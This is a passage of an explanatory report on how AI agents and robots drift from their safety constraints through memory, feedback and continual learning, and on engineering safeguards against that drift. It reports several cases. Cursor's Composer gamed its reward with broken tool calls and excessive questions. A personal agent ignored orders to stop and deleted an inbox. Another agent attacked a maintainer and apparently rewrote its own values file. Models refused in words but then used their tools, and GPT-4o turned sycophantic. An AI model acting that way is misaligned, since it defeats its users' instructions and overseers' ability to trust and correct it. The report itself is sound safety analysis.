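As these agents' memories grew during use, unsafe behavior rose early and then stayed high, and safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. The refund agent, by contrast, collapsed at one point. It is therefore only roughly true that failures through memory are sudden and failures through weights are gradual. A single record that seems to offer a general rule can change behavior at once, but hundreds of records that each slightly favor action can also change it over weeks.

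In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that violations also increased gradually in office assistants and in agents that work directly on a user's computer. Their first difficulty was showing that memory caused the increase. When they ran an email agent on a real Enron employee's mailbox from before the company's collapse, violations accumulated whether or not the agent had a memory, because the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive.

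The researchers saved copies of the agent's memory at different sizes and tested each copy with the same requests. They counted a violation as *memory-induced* only if the agent responded to a request unsafely with memory and safely without it, and the unsafe content could be traced to something the agent had retrieved. The rate of these violations rose as memory accumulated, and the content of the records mattered much more than their order. In one of the paper's illustrations, an assistant at a medical practice answers a diabetic patient's question with details from another diabetic patient's file. Because some of the requests had already caused trouble in a pilot run, the rates show a trend but don't estimate how often such violations happen in offices.

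Biased feedback seems to strengthen the effect. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tested agents whose memories already contained misleading material. Their average failure rates over three rounds were 75.9%, 75.2% and 80.1%. When users also gave biased feedback, the rate rose from 71.6% to 84.9% and then 87.8%.

### Could a robot reason its way out of a constraint?

A system that keeps learning might also change its constraints by thinking about them. So far this is only an argument, which the essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* sets out in most detail. The essay uses the researcher Richard Ngo's term *value systematization* for the process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo's example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and ends up a utilitarian.

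The essay gives several reasons to expect such reflection. An agent that plans well has to ask whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, and it may start asking the same about its larger goals. Its goals sometimes conflict, so it has to rank them. It also meets situations in which nobody has told it what people would want. Some developers encourage reflection. Until recently, a model's conclusions disappeared at the end of a conversation, but a system that keeps learning can save them.

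The household robot faces this kind of conflict when it has to deliver something promptly but also slow down near people. It might write in its memory, "The purpose of slowing down is to avoid collisions. I have not had one in a year, so I only need to slow down when a collision is likely." Each step sounds sensible, but the conclusion removes the safety margin for a child who suddenly changes direction.

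One objection is that a system can think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth having, and developers may deliberately build it that way. The essay notes that several other researchers disagree with its view of what triggers value systematization. According to the essay, monitors could catch worrying changes if the system has to reason and store its conclusions in plain language.

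The closest experiment was mildly reassuring. Liu and colleagues ran agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file containing their core instructions. Some models rewrote it extensively, while agents that started with strict safety rules mostly left it alone. The team then gave four models a file that one of the agents had rewritten and tried 30 attacks using instructions hidden in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often than before on all four models. The largest drop was from 53.3% to 33.3%, but two of the drops were only one attack each.

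The agents had been reading a forum with an unusual amount of security advice (34 of its 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness), so their rewritten files may just reflect what they read. The study also didn't test whether agents keep a constraint after reasoning about its purpose, which is different from resisting hidden instructions.

### From one robot to the whole fleet

If robots share a memory store, a lesson learned in one household can reach all of them. "The owner gets annoyed when I slow down in the hallway" may be true of one owner, but as a shared record it could affect robots in homes with small children. The essay on continual learning calls this *memetic spread*. It also cites Alex Mallen's argument that a wish for long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because it gives a system a reason to pass its values on to later copies. An ordinary bad lesson can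 spread without any such wish.

Language agents provide some evidence for the ordinary kind. *Memory Contagion* (2026) reports that an evaluator's bias, such as a preference for longer answers, can enter the stored experience and reach later agents that use the same store. The effect was detectable when 20% of the memories carried the bias, but it did not appear in every agent system.

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether an unwanted goal can pass from one agent to another through memory. They gave one agent a prompt containing such a goal, in a session where it had no means of acting on it. A second agent, with a normal prompt and an unrelated task, then started work with the first agent's memory. The second agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs. The rate was 18% when the first agent's prompt described only what it cared about,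 without naming a goal, and zero when the first agent also had a normal prompt.

The team had searched automatically for prompts that produced this behavior, so the percentages show that transfer is possible, not how often it would occur unprompted. In five of eight tests in which unrelated notes accumulated, stored goals remained about as effective after 100 further sessions. In another test, the behavior stopped after a later agent recognized the stored goal as malicious and added a warning, which shows that shared memory can also spread corrections.

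Some researchers go further and argue that safety must decline in any closed group of agents that learn from one another. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (a different team from the one behind Learning While Deploying), base this on an inequality from information theory:

$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t)$$

Here π* stands for ideally safe behavior, Θ_t for the state of all the agents after round t, and I for how much information Θ_t contains about π*. The inequality means that, without outside correction, this information can't increase, though it can stay the same. Showing that it declines requires further assumptions, mainly that rare kinds of safe behavior drop out of the data the agents learn from. A home robot's owner can correct it, so a household fleet need not be closed to outside correction.

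Their experiment is more informative than the proof. Groups of agents built on a small model, Qwen3 8B, learned from one another for 20 rounds. When the agents learned through memory, their resistance to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) fell slowly, and their truthfulness fell faster, perhaps because they kept summarizing and repeating one another's mistakes. The paper's anecdotes from Moltbook, such as agents joining an invented religion called Crustafarianism, are weaker evidence about closed societies of agents, because Liu and colleagues found signs of heavy human influence on that forum.

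### Drift within a single session

An agent's behavior can also change during one long session without any lasting learning, because each step depends on the transcript so far. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, gave seven older models four tasks, each limited to ten turns. In one, a user asked the agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Four models, including GPT-4o, refused in words and then used their tools anyway. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 refused and did nothing further.

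The scoring counted any tool use on this task as a failure, even reading the file, and the main comparison ran each model only once. The result shows that a verbal refusal doesn't guarantee that the model won't act, but it is weak evidence that safety declines with each turn.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports larger drift over long use, with task success falling from 87.3% to 50.6% and detectable drift appearing after a median of 73 interactions. These figures all come from simulated workflows, not deployed agents. The refund and household experiments also used simulated surroundings, but real language models made the decisions. Rath modeled the agents' behavior as well, so the figures depend on the assumptions in that model.

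An engineer who sees a robot skip its pause can often separate these causes by repeating the situation. If the robot pauses again after a restart with its memory intact, something in the earlier session probably caused the skip. If it pauses only with the memory store switched off, a stored record is the cause. If it skips the pause even then, the engineer can run the reference version in the same hallway. If the reference version pauses, that suggests the cause is in the robot's weights.

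## Incidents in deployed systems

After a real incident, outsiders can rarely rerun the situation with the system's memory switched off or with the reference version instead. Two companies, OpenAI and Cursor, have explained in some detail how their language models learned bad behavior from users' reactions. In most other well-known cases, including the most famous one, it is less clear that learning was the cause.

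### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within hours the bot was posting racist messages. Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours, as the BBC reported in *Tay*, and then took it off Twitter for the foreseeable future. It also deleted as many as 96,000 of Tay's posts.

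The evidence that Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned racism from the internet is weak, although people usually tell the story that way. Some of the worst posts came from users who asked Tay to repeat their words, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016). Repeating text on request requires no learning, so those posts are not evidence of it. Tay composed other offensive posts itself, and eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes a progression from parroting to generating. That progression is consistent with learning from users, but also with simply responding to the current conversation.

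Microsoft blamed its chatbot Tay's offensive posts on a coordinated attack that exploited an undisclosed vulnerability. Users' messages therefore probably changed Tay's behavior, but outsiders can't tell whether those messages changed its weights, went into a memory or only affected the current exchange. They also can't tell whether Tay had a trained constraint against such posts or, if it did, which one failed. The incident is good evidence that strangers will attack a system that learns from the public, but we can learn little from it about how learning erodes a constraint.

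### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, is much better documented. The company finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and the model became noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy, so a trained constraint had weakened.

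The change was in the model's weights. OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning that combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

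A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply 0.5 points higher. If the ratings have weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the honest reply's overall advantage is

$$0.3(1-w) - 0.5w = 0.3 - 0.8w$$

A change that gives the ratings a weight of 0.2 leaves honesty ahead of flattery by 0.14. A second change of the same size raises the weight to 0.4 and puts flattery ahead by 0.02. An engineer who tested either change alone would have seen nothing wrong.

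OpenAI tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations looked fine, but none of those required for release tracked sycophancy, and the company had not told its expert testers to look for it. Some of these testers said the model felt "slightly off", though several were more concerned about tone and style. A small group of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed the users' approval against the testers' unease and decided to release the model, a decision it later called wrong.

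OpenAI's explanation is that the A/B test lacked the right signals, but the test's weakness goes a little further. The company's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the same kind of rating had just become a training reward. A model trained to earn good ratings should do well on such a test even if it has become less honest. Likewise, if an owner's praise trains a household robot, the owner's satisfaction is a poor test of whether the robot still pauses in the hallway.

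OpenAI began the release on a Thursday, and by Sunday it could see from user feedback and internal signals that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and began a rollback to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took around 24 hours. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavior problems block a launch.

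The repair was fairly simple because OpenAI had trained the update in-house and released it as a single version, and the old version was still available. The update wasn't online learning, although part of its training signal came from deployed use. How much the ratings contributed is uncertain. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and the longer account describes the diagnosis as an early assessment. Neither account includes the obvious check of training the same update without the ratings and comparing the two.

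### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent and trains the agent's model, Composer, on users' reactions. Of the commercial systems with a detailed public account of their failures, Composer comes closest to continual learning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and two colleagues at Cursor, describes the training.

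Each round begins with billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes) from sessions with the current version. Cursor's software converts what users did into reward signals, and a training run adjusts all of the model's weights. Automated tests then check the new version for significant regressions, and Cursor releases it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours, so running it continuously would produce more than thirty new versions a week.

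The company works this fast because training is more reliable when the data comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. Older data raises the risk of strengthening a behavior past the point where it helps. In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Through the loop, Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One involved *tool calls*, the structured commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor's software originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures never counted against it.

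These broken calls don't require any plan, though Jackson and colleagues call them deliberate. On a hard task, most valid attempts fail, so training makes valid attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, the lost probability goes to other responses. Broken calls were never penalized, so their share could grow even though they never earned a reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. The researchers don't mention who spotted the problem or how long it had lasted.

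The other habit was harder to recognize as a fault. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and code that it didn't write could not lower its score. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad one loses 1 point, and a question to the user earns nothing. If an edit has probability *p* of being good, its expected reward is

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

This is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so the model does better by asking a question on risky edits, and Composer learned to do that. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never penalized asking too often. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, but it hasn't published the new formula or said how long the decline lasted.

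In both cases, Composer could no longer be expected to make a real attempt at its task. Neither failure broke a safety limit, and a reviewer who treated clarifying questions as a sign of caution would have scored the second change as an improvement. Robot fleets could develop similar habits. If an operator discards every run that ends in an emergency stop, the robots may learn to trigger emergency stops on difficult jobs.

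### Do real users expose the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that models trained this way have more chances to game their rewards, since every step between the user's action and the reward is something to exploit. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users want their code to work and react when it doesn't. Each attempt at cheating therefore "essentially becomes a bug report", which the company can use to improve the training.

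An edit that a programmer keeps is harder to fake than a high score on a fixed test. A company that can release a new version every five hours can also release a correction quickly, and Cursor did correct both problems.

But neither of Cursor's examples clearly supports the argument. Monitoring, rather than complaints, revealed the excess questions, and the researchers don't say what revealed the broken calls. The argument also holds only if the reward captures what users want, as the researchers themselves say. GPT-4o's users gave good ratings to the behavior that OpenAI later had to remove. Users can also object only to what they notice, and a programmer may never find out that an agent skipped a security check. A child in the hallway has no way to rate the robot.

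Users' feedback may also arrive more slowly in future. Composer currently gets it within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks and get feedback only every few hours or less often, and it is adapting the feedback loop to match. There will be less feedback, but the company expects it to be clearer because users will be judging a finished result. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations. Each version would need its own tests and would have fewer users who could notice a fault.

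### Personal agents that lost or rewrote their instructions

Personal agents often store instructions and lessons in text files. Most documented cases from 2026 involve OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and can use the owner's email and other accounts.

The best-known case involves Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to go through an inbox and suggest what to delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. Over about three minutes Yue sent it increasingly urgent orders to stop, but it kept going until Yue ran to the computer to shut it down. The developer Simon Willison reproduced the orders on his weblog. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*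 (2026) lists only an attempt to delete emails.

According to Yue, the size of the inbox triggered *compaction*. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. She says the summary left out the instruction to wait. This is plausible but not certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and may have missed one.

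If Yue is right, the agent didn't learn anything, and the constraint failed because it existed only as a sentence in the transcript. The setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox, which was evidently too small to trigger compaction. Tests of an agent with a memory therefore need as much stored material as the agent will have in use, or they may never reach the conditions in which an instruction disappears.

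The opposite problem, in which a system keeps following an outdated instruction, can last much longer. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. The instruction stayed in the tool's memory file after much of the best material in the field had moved to preprints and company reports. The tool left these out for months without producing an error, and Illingworth found the rule only after colleagues kept sending papers the tool should have found. This was harder to notice than the deletions, which Yue saw within minutes, because users don't see the papers a tool leaves out.

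Some OpenClaw failures probably have nothing to do with memory. After the software engineer Chris Boyd gave the agent access to a messaging app, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). This looks like an ordinary malfunction, since Boyd had only started using the agent at the end of January and the report came out on February 4.

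### The agent with a "soul" file

The closest case to a change of values involves MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent that an anonymous operator set up to fix bugs in scientific software. In February 2026 it submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to take responsibility for new code. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh's character. Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

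OpenClaw agents have a file called SOUL.md that describes their personality, and the standard version includes an instruction for the agent to update it. Rathbun's file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included the headings "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It also had a rule against being an "asshole", which did not prevent the attack. In a statement quoted on the discussion forum Hacker News, the operator did not know when some of these lines had appeared, and guessed that the cause was "configuration drift" after the agent joined Moltbook, the social network for AI agents.

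That would make this a real case of an agent rewriting its own values, but the evidence is inconclusive. Shambaugh discussed the possibilities in a follow-up, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*. Many lines in the file match the style of AI writing, which suggests that the agent edited it. Others contain mistakes that look human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" The operator also had a motive to play down their own part, and the only activity logs are of the agent's actions on the code-sharing site GitHub.

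Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an AI. Even if the agent acted alone, the operator may have written the combative lines in its file. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote some of them and the agent wrote others. In the Moltbook experiment by Liu and colleagues, agents that started with strict safety rules mostly left their files alone. Rathbun's file had few rules of any kind, and everything outside them was "fair game".

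Shambaugh, the target, raised the alarm. The operator had barely supervised the agent and, after negative reactions came in, told it only to "act more professional". The agent posted an apology, but the operator left it running for six days after the attack. The agent became inactive on GitHub after Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down. If the operator had saved a dated copy of SOUL.md after every edit, anyone could have checked when the lines appeared.

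Neither Yue's nor Rathbun's case confirms the sudden collapse seen in the simulated refund experiment.

### Robots and self-driving cars

There seems to be no confirmed public case of a physical robot whose values drifted through learning after deployment. The evidence for this absence is stronger for self-driving cars, whose problems are recorded in traffic citations and recall filings, than for robots in homes and factories.

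Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the most useful example because its cars rely heavily on machine learning. Waymo (2023) said it improves the cars through regular software updates and tests each update before sending it to the whole fleet. Experience from one car can therefore affect all the others, but only through these updates.

In 2025 people in San Francisco noticed that Waymo's cars had become more aggressive. The cars would start to roll at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, which SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) noted is technically illegal. This wasn't drift, because people at Waymo had decided to change the cars' priorities. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that, according to a Waymo manager, the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive"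 because overly passive ones disrupt traffic. Pedestrians could not have known this from the curb, where the change looked very much like that of the household robot that gradually stops slowing down for a child.

In a more serious case, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus with its red lights flashing. Waymo announced a recall in December, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, lists 12 related citations between September 25 and November 14, 2025, and no collisions. As a remedy, Waymo updated the software so that it no longer prioritizes moving out of other vehicles' way.

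This was a failure of values in the sense that the car wrongly put clearing the road ahead of stopping for a school bus. Based on what is known, the cause was faulty software. Calling it drift would require evidence that learning after deployment had changed the car's priorities, and no such evidence is public so far.

It is also unclear whether the update worked. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. This suggests that some cars were still passing stopped buses. It doesn't show that the cars got worse, because the citations before the fix span about seven weeks and the period after it is almost a year long. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz,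 2026) reports that Waymo issued two more recalls later that month, over closed freeway lanes and places where people direct traffic by hand. Those also look like software faults rather than learned drift.

### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

Few robots could have drifted in this way, because few seem to learn on the device itself. When a company pools its robots' experience and sends out releases, as Waymo does, learned drift would look to the public like any other bad update, and only the company could trace it to the training data.

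Reporting systems also depend on events such as a collision, a citation or a complaint. A home robot that passes a child slightly faster each month triggers no report until it hits someone. Police officers and other drivers watch how a car behaves on the road, but the owner may be the only person watching a home robot, and may be pleased that it works faster.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 learning robots work for a year, a fraction *p* of them drift, and each case has a probability *d* of becoming public. The chance of seeing no reports at all is

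$$(1 - pd)^{1000}$$

The chance of a year without reports stays above 5% as long as *p*, the share of robots that have drifted, is less than about 0.003/*d*, where *d* is the share of cases that become public. If every case became public, a year without reports would suggest that fewer than about 0.3% of the robots had drifted. If only one case in fifty did, drift in up to 15% of them would be compatible with the same result. For home robots, both the number that learn in service and the share of cases that would become public are unknown.

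## Deciding what the robot may learn and from whom

The public is unlikely to notice if a home robot's limits gradually weaken, so someone has to decide before delivery what learning may change. The simplest tool is a written register of which limits never change in the field, which settings an authorized person may change, and which skills and preferences the robot may adapt freely.

### A register for a kitchen robot

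The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from a safety standard.

| Behavior | What may change it | Who answers for it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when anyone says "stop" or presses the button | Nothing in the field | Maker's safety engineer | Stop commands in different voices, halfway through different chores |
| Moves its hand at 0.3 m/s or less within a meter of a person | Nothing in the field | Maker's safety engineer | Measured speed past a moving dummy, with glasses, laundry and empty hands |
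| Never hands a child anything sharp or hot | Nothing in the field | Maker's safety engineer | Requests in a child's voice, some for objects absent from training |
| Stays out of chosen rooms | An adult account holder | That adult | An errand whose shortest route crosses the room |
| Pauses before passing someone in the hallway | An adult account holder, between one and five seconds | That adult | Timed passes in that hallway |
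| Loads the dishwasher and puts glasses away | Learning from anyone in the household | Maker's product team | Breakages per week, then the first three tests again |

The maker can still revise a limit marked "Nothing in the field" in a new release, after a full evaluation. The dishwasher entry includes the safety tests because changes to a freely changing skill could also alter the limits above it if they share weights.

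An entry does little without a test, as OpenAI found when none of its release tests covered its rule against sycophancy. Vague entries such as "be careful around children" also do little, because it is unclear what would count as a robot failing them.

When deciding whether feedback may change a robot's behavior, it helps to ask who would get hurt by the change and whether the person giving feedback would mind. An owner will object to a broken glass but may welcome a robot that moves faster in the hallway, even if that puts other people at risk.

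The right register also depends on where the robot works. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose tying each permission to one robot, one kind of task and one site, with a named responsible person. In their example, a care-home resident tells a robot, "Give me my insulin." Even if the robot can fetch it, it should decline, alert a nurse and record the request. They point out that existing robot standards cover collision forces and emergency stops but not whether a robot recognizes the limits of its authority.

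Their scheme also gives less autonomy to robots that learn more freely. A robot with frozen software or tested updates can reach the second-highest of six autonomy levels. One that learns on site can reach only the level below, and one that learns from a fleet must work under supervision unless each site controls its own updates. The scheme is a company's proposal, and nobody has shown that its cutoffs are right, but it does make makers accept closer supervision if their robots learn without testing.

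### Keeping a limit outside the learner

The safest place for a limit is somewhere that learning can't reach. The simplest version is a cap between the policy and the motors:

$$u = \max(-u_{\max}, \min(u_{\max}, u_{\text{policy}}))$$

If the motor controller caps the hand's speed at 0.3 m/s, no policy update can make it move faster. Engineers can cap force in the same way. But a cap that always applies slows the robot even in an empty kitchen, and it doesn't stop the hand from moving slowly into someone's face.

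A *control barrier function* makes the limit depend on the situation. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe, such as *h* = *d* − 0.5, where *d* is the distance in meters between the hand and a child. A filter then enforces

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where α is a positive constant. The robot may approach the boundary, but it has to approach more slowly as it gets closer. With α = 1 per second and a child standing still, the hand may approach at 1 m/s from 1.5 meters away and at 0.2 m/s from 0.7 meters, and it has to stop at half a meter. The condition implies that *h* never falls below its starting value times e<sup>−αt</sup>, so a robot that starts on the safe side stays there.

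If the policy's command meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces the command with the closest one that meets it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the theory and shows that such a controller also steers the robot back if noise pushes it slightly over the boundary. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes how researchers have put these filters around vision-language-action models without changing the policy.

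The guarantee has conditions. If the child walks toward the robot at 1 m/s, the hand has to retreat at 0.5 m/s at a distance of one meter, which it can't do with a wall behind it. The simple condition also isn't enough for an arm that receives acceleration commands, because the arm's speed can't change instantly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) warns that a guarantee based on a model of the robot doesn't hold if the real machine differs much from the model, as it could if its brakes were worn.

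The register should also include the constant α. Raising α from 1 to 3 triples the permitted approach speed but leaves the half-meter boundary unchanged, so an algorithm that tuned α for faster deliveries could weaken the limit without changing the policy.

### A backup that takes over

Another arrangement, the *Simplex architecture*, pairs the learned controller with a monitor and a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. The monitor hands control to the backup when the learned controller is about to take the robot out of the safe region. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar system on an F-16 fighter jet, with a human in place of the learned controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn and the jet dived. The system detected the coming crash, leveled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

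In the original design, the backup then stays in control permanently, which would be impractical in a kitchen. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that returns control to the neural controller afterwards and retrains it while the system is running. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup.

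The backup needs a safer plan than freezing in place, because the robot may be holding a hot pan over a child. Eide and Holt propose that the robot secure the object, announce the problem, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person, and then wait.

This design is attractive for a learning robot because, according to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is true. The learner must be able to reach the motors only through the gate, and the gate must correctly identify the whole set of permitted actions instead of testing each proposal separately.

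Retries are the reason for the second condition. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe movements and the planner tries again after every rejection. If its proposals are all unsafe and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

after ten tries, and 92% after fifty. The planner doesn't need to be looking for a loophole.

Even a sound gate has to be extremely reliable. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. The bound Wan and colleagues prove adds up the gate's chance of failure at every decision. To keep the gate's share of that bound below 1% a day over 10,000 decisions, the chance of failure at each one would have to be below one in a million.

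A filter can also hide drift. The policy may propose faster and faster movements near a child while the filter slows every one, so the violation rate stays at zero until a sensor fails. Engineers can catch this by recording how often the filter steps in.

### What a barrier cannot express

Sensors can measure distance, speed and force, but whether an object is safe to hand to a child depends on what it is, how hot it is and how old the child is. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) gives the similar example of a robot carrying a cup of water over a laptop. Nothing collides, but a spill would ruin the laptop. The paper's filter uses a language model to identify such combinations of objects and a barrier function to keep the cup away from the laptop.

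A barrier can also be learned. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested one on a real robot arm that had to avoid spilling the contents of a bag. The unfiltered policy always spilled them, and a cruder filter that switched between controllers allowed little useful movement.

Both methods make the limit depend on a learned model. If that model mistakes scissors for a spoon, the filter will work as designed but enforce the wrong limit. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two robot-reasoning models on unsafe instructions in simulated scenes. The models refused 80% and 56% of the most direct instructions but only 20% and 36% of the subtlest. The team also found policies that moved smoothly and without collisions to the wrong object, an error that a distance filter would allow. Engineers should therefore keep the model that recognizes hazards separate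 from the policy, freeze it between releases and test it on its own. Otherwise the limit can drift again as learning changes what the robot recognizes.

Sometimes no amount of training will help a robot choose correctly. Two mugs may look identical although one holds cold tea and the other scalding tea, and a robot that has to tell them apart needs a temperature sensor. A theorem by Wan and colleagues implies that if the robot's sensors can't distinguish the mugs at all, its chance of wrongly handing over the hot one plus its chance of wrongly withholding the cold one is at least 100%.

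### Separating the parts inside the learner

Limits that can't be written as a barrier have to stay in the learned system. Designers often divide that system into a frozen backbone, small trainable modules and a separate memory. There is good evidence that such systems can still adapt. In *Adapt On-the-Go*, Chen, Chada and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged robot choose among pretrained behaviors and adjust them as conditions changed. Their method adapted more than twice as efficiently as existing ones, and the robot could walk forward with roller skates on its feet. But the study concerns skills and doesn't test whether constraints survive adaptation.

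The evidence on constraints is less encouraging. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent that refused far fewer malicious requests once it used its stored strategies. Its weights never changed, but a model with fixed weights can still behave differently when its inputs change.

Limiting what the trainable module can do offers more protection. If the frozen policy passes a child at 0.25 m/s and the module can change that speed by at most 0.05 m/s, the robot can't exceed 0.30 m/s. But small changes add up. A sideways drift of 0.05 m/s brings the robot's hand 20 centimeters closer to the child in four seconds, so a limit on speed doesn't guarantee a safe distance. The module may also take the robot into situations where the frozen policy would go faster.

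The robot's memory should have a similar boundary. The robot can record where the wine glasses go, but it should not have permission to edit the register, and the software should ignore any memory that contradicts a fixed entry. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer, could edit the file that defined its character.

Designers can also make the constraint part of training. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave a robot arm a reward for reaching a target and a separate cost for turning its joints too far. When the cost is well over its limit, an update only reduces the cost. When it is well under, the update only increases the reward. In between, the algorithm removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with the other. After the move from simulation to the target system,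 the team tightened the cost limit to 10% of its earlier value and also penalized changes to important weights.

This supplies the constraint gradient, which ordinary task training does not compute. It works only for limits that someone has expressed as a number, and the limit in this experiment concerned the arm's joints, not people.

### Screening corrections

A person who corrects a robot may want something the robot can't represent. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studied this problem with a robot arm that carried cups. The arm represented people's wishes as weights on a few features, such as the cup's distance from the table. If someone twists the arm to keep a cup upright and the robot has no feature for tilt, an ordinary learning method may wrongly treat the twist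 as a preference about the cup's distance from the table.

Their method compares the actual push, *u*, with *u*\*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The robot's confidence that it understands the correction is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

where *k* and λ are constants. A push straight toward the table is an efficient way to lower the cup, so the difference in the denominator is small and confidence is high. A mostly sideways push that happens to lower the cup wastes effort. If the difference grows from 0.1 to 2, confidence falls to a twentieth.

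From data on earlier pushes with known purposes, the robot converts this confidence into a probability *p* that the correction fits something it can represent. In simplified form, it then updates its weights θ by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, p\, \Delta\Phi$$
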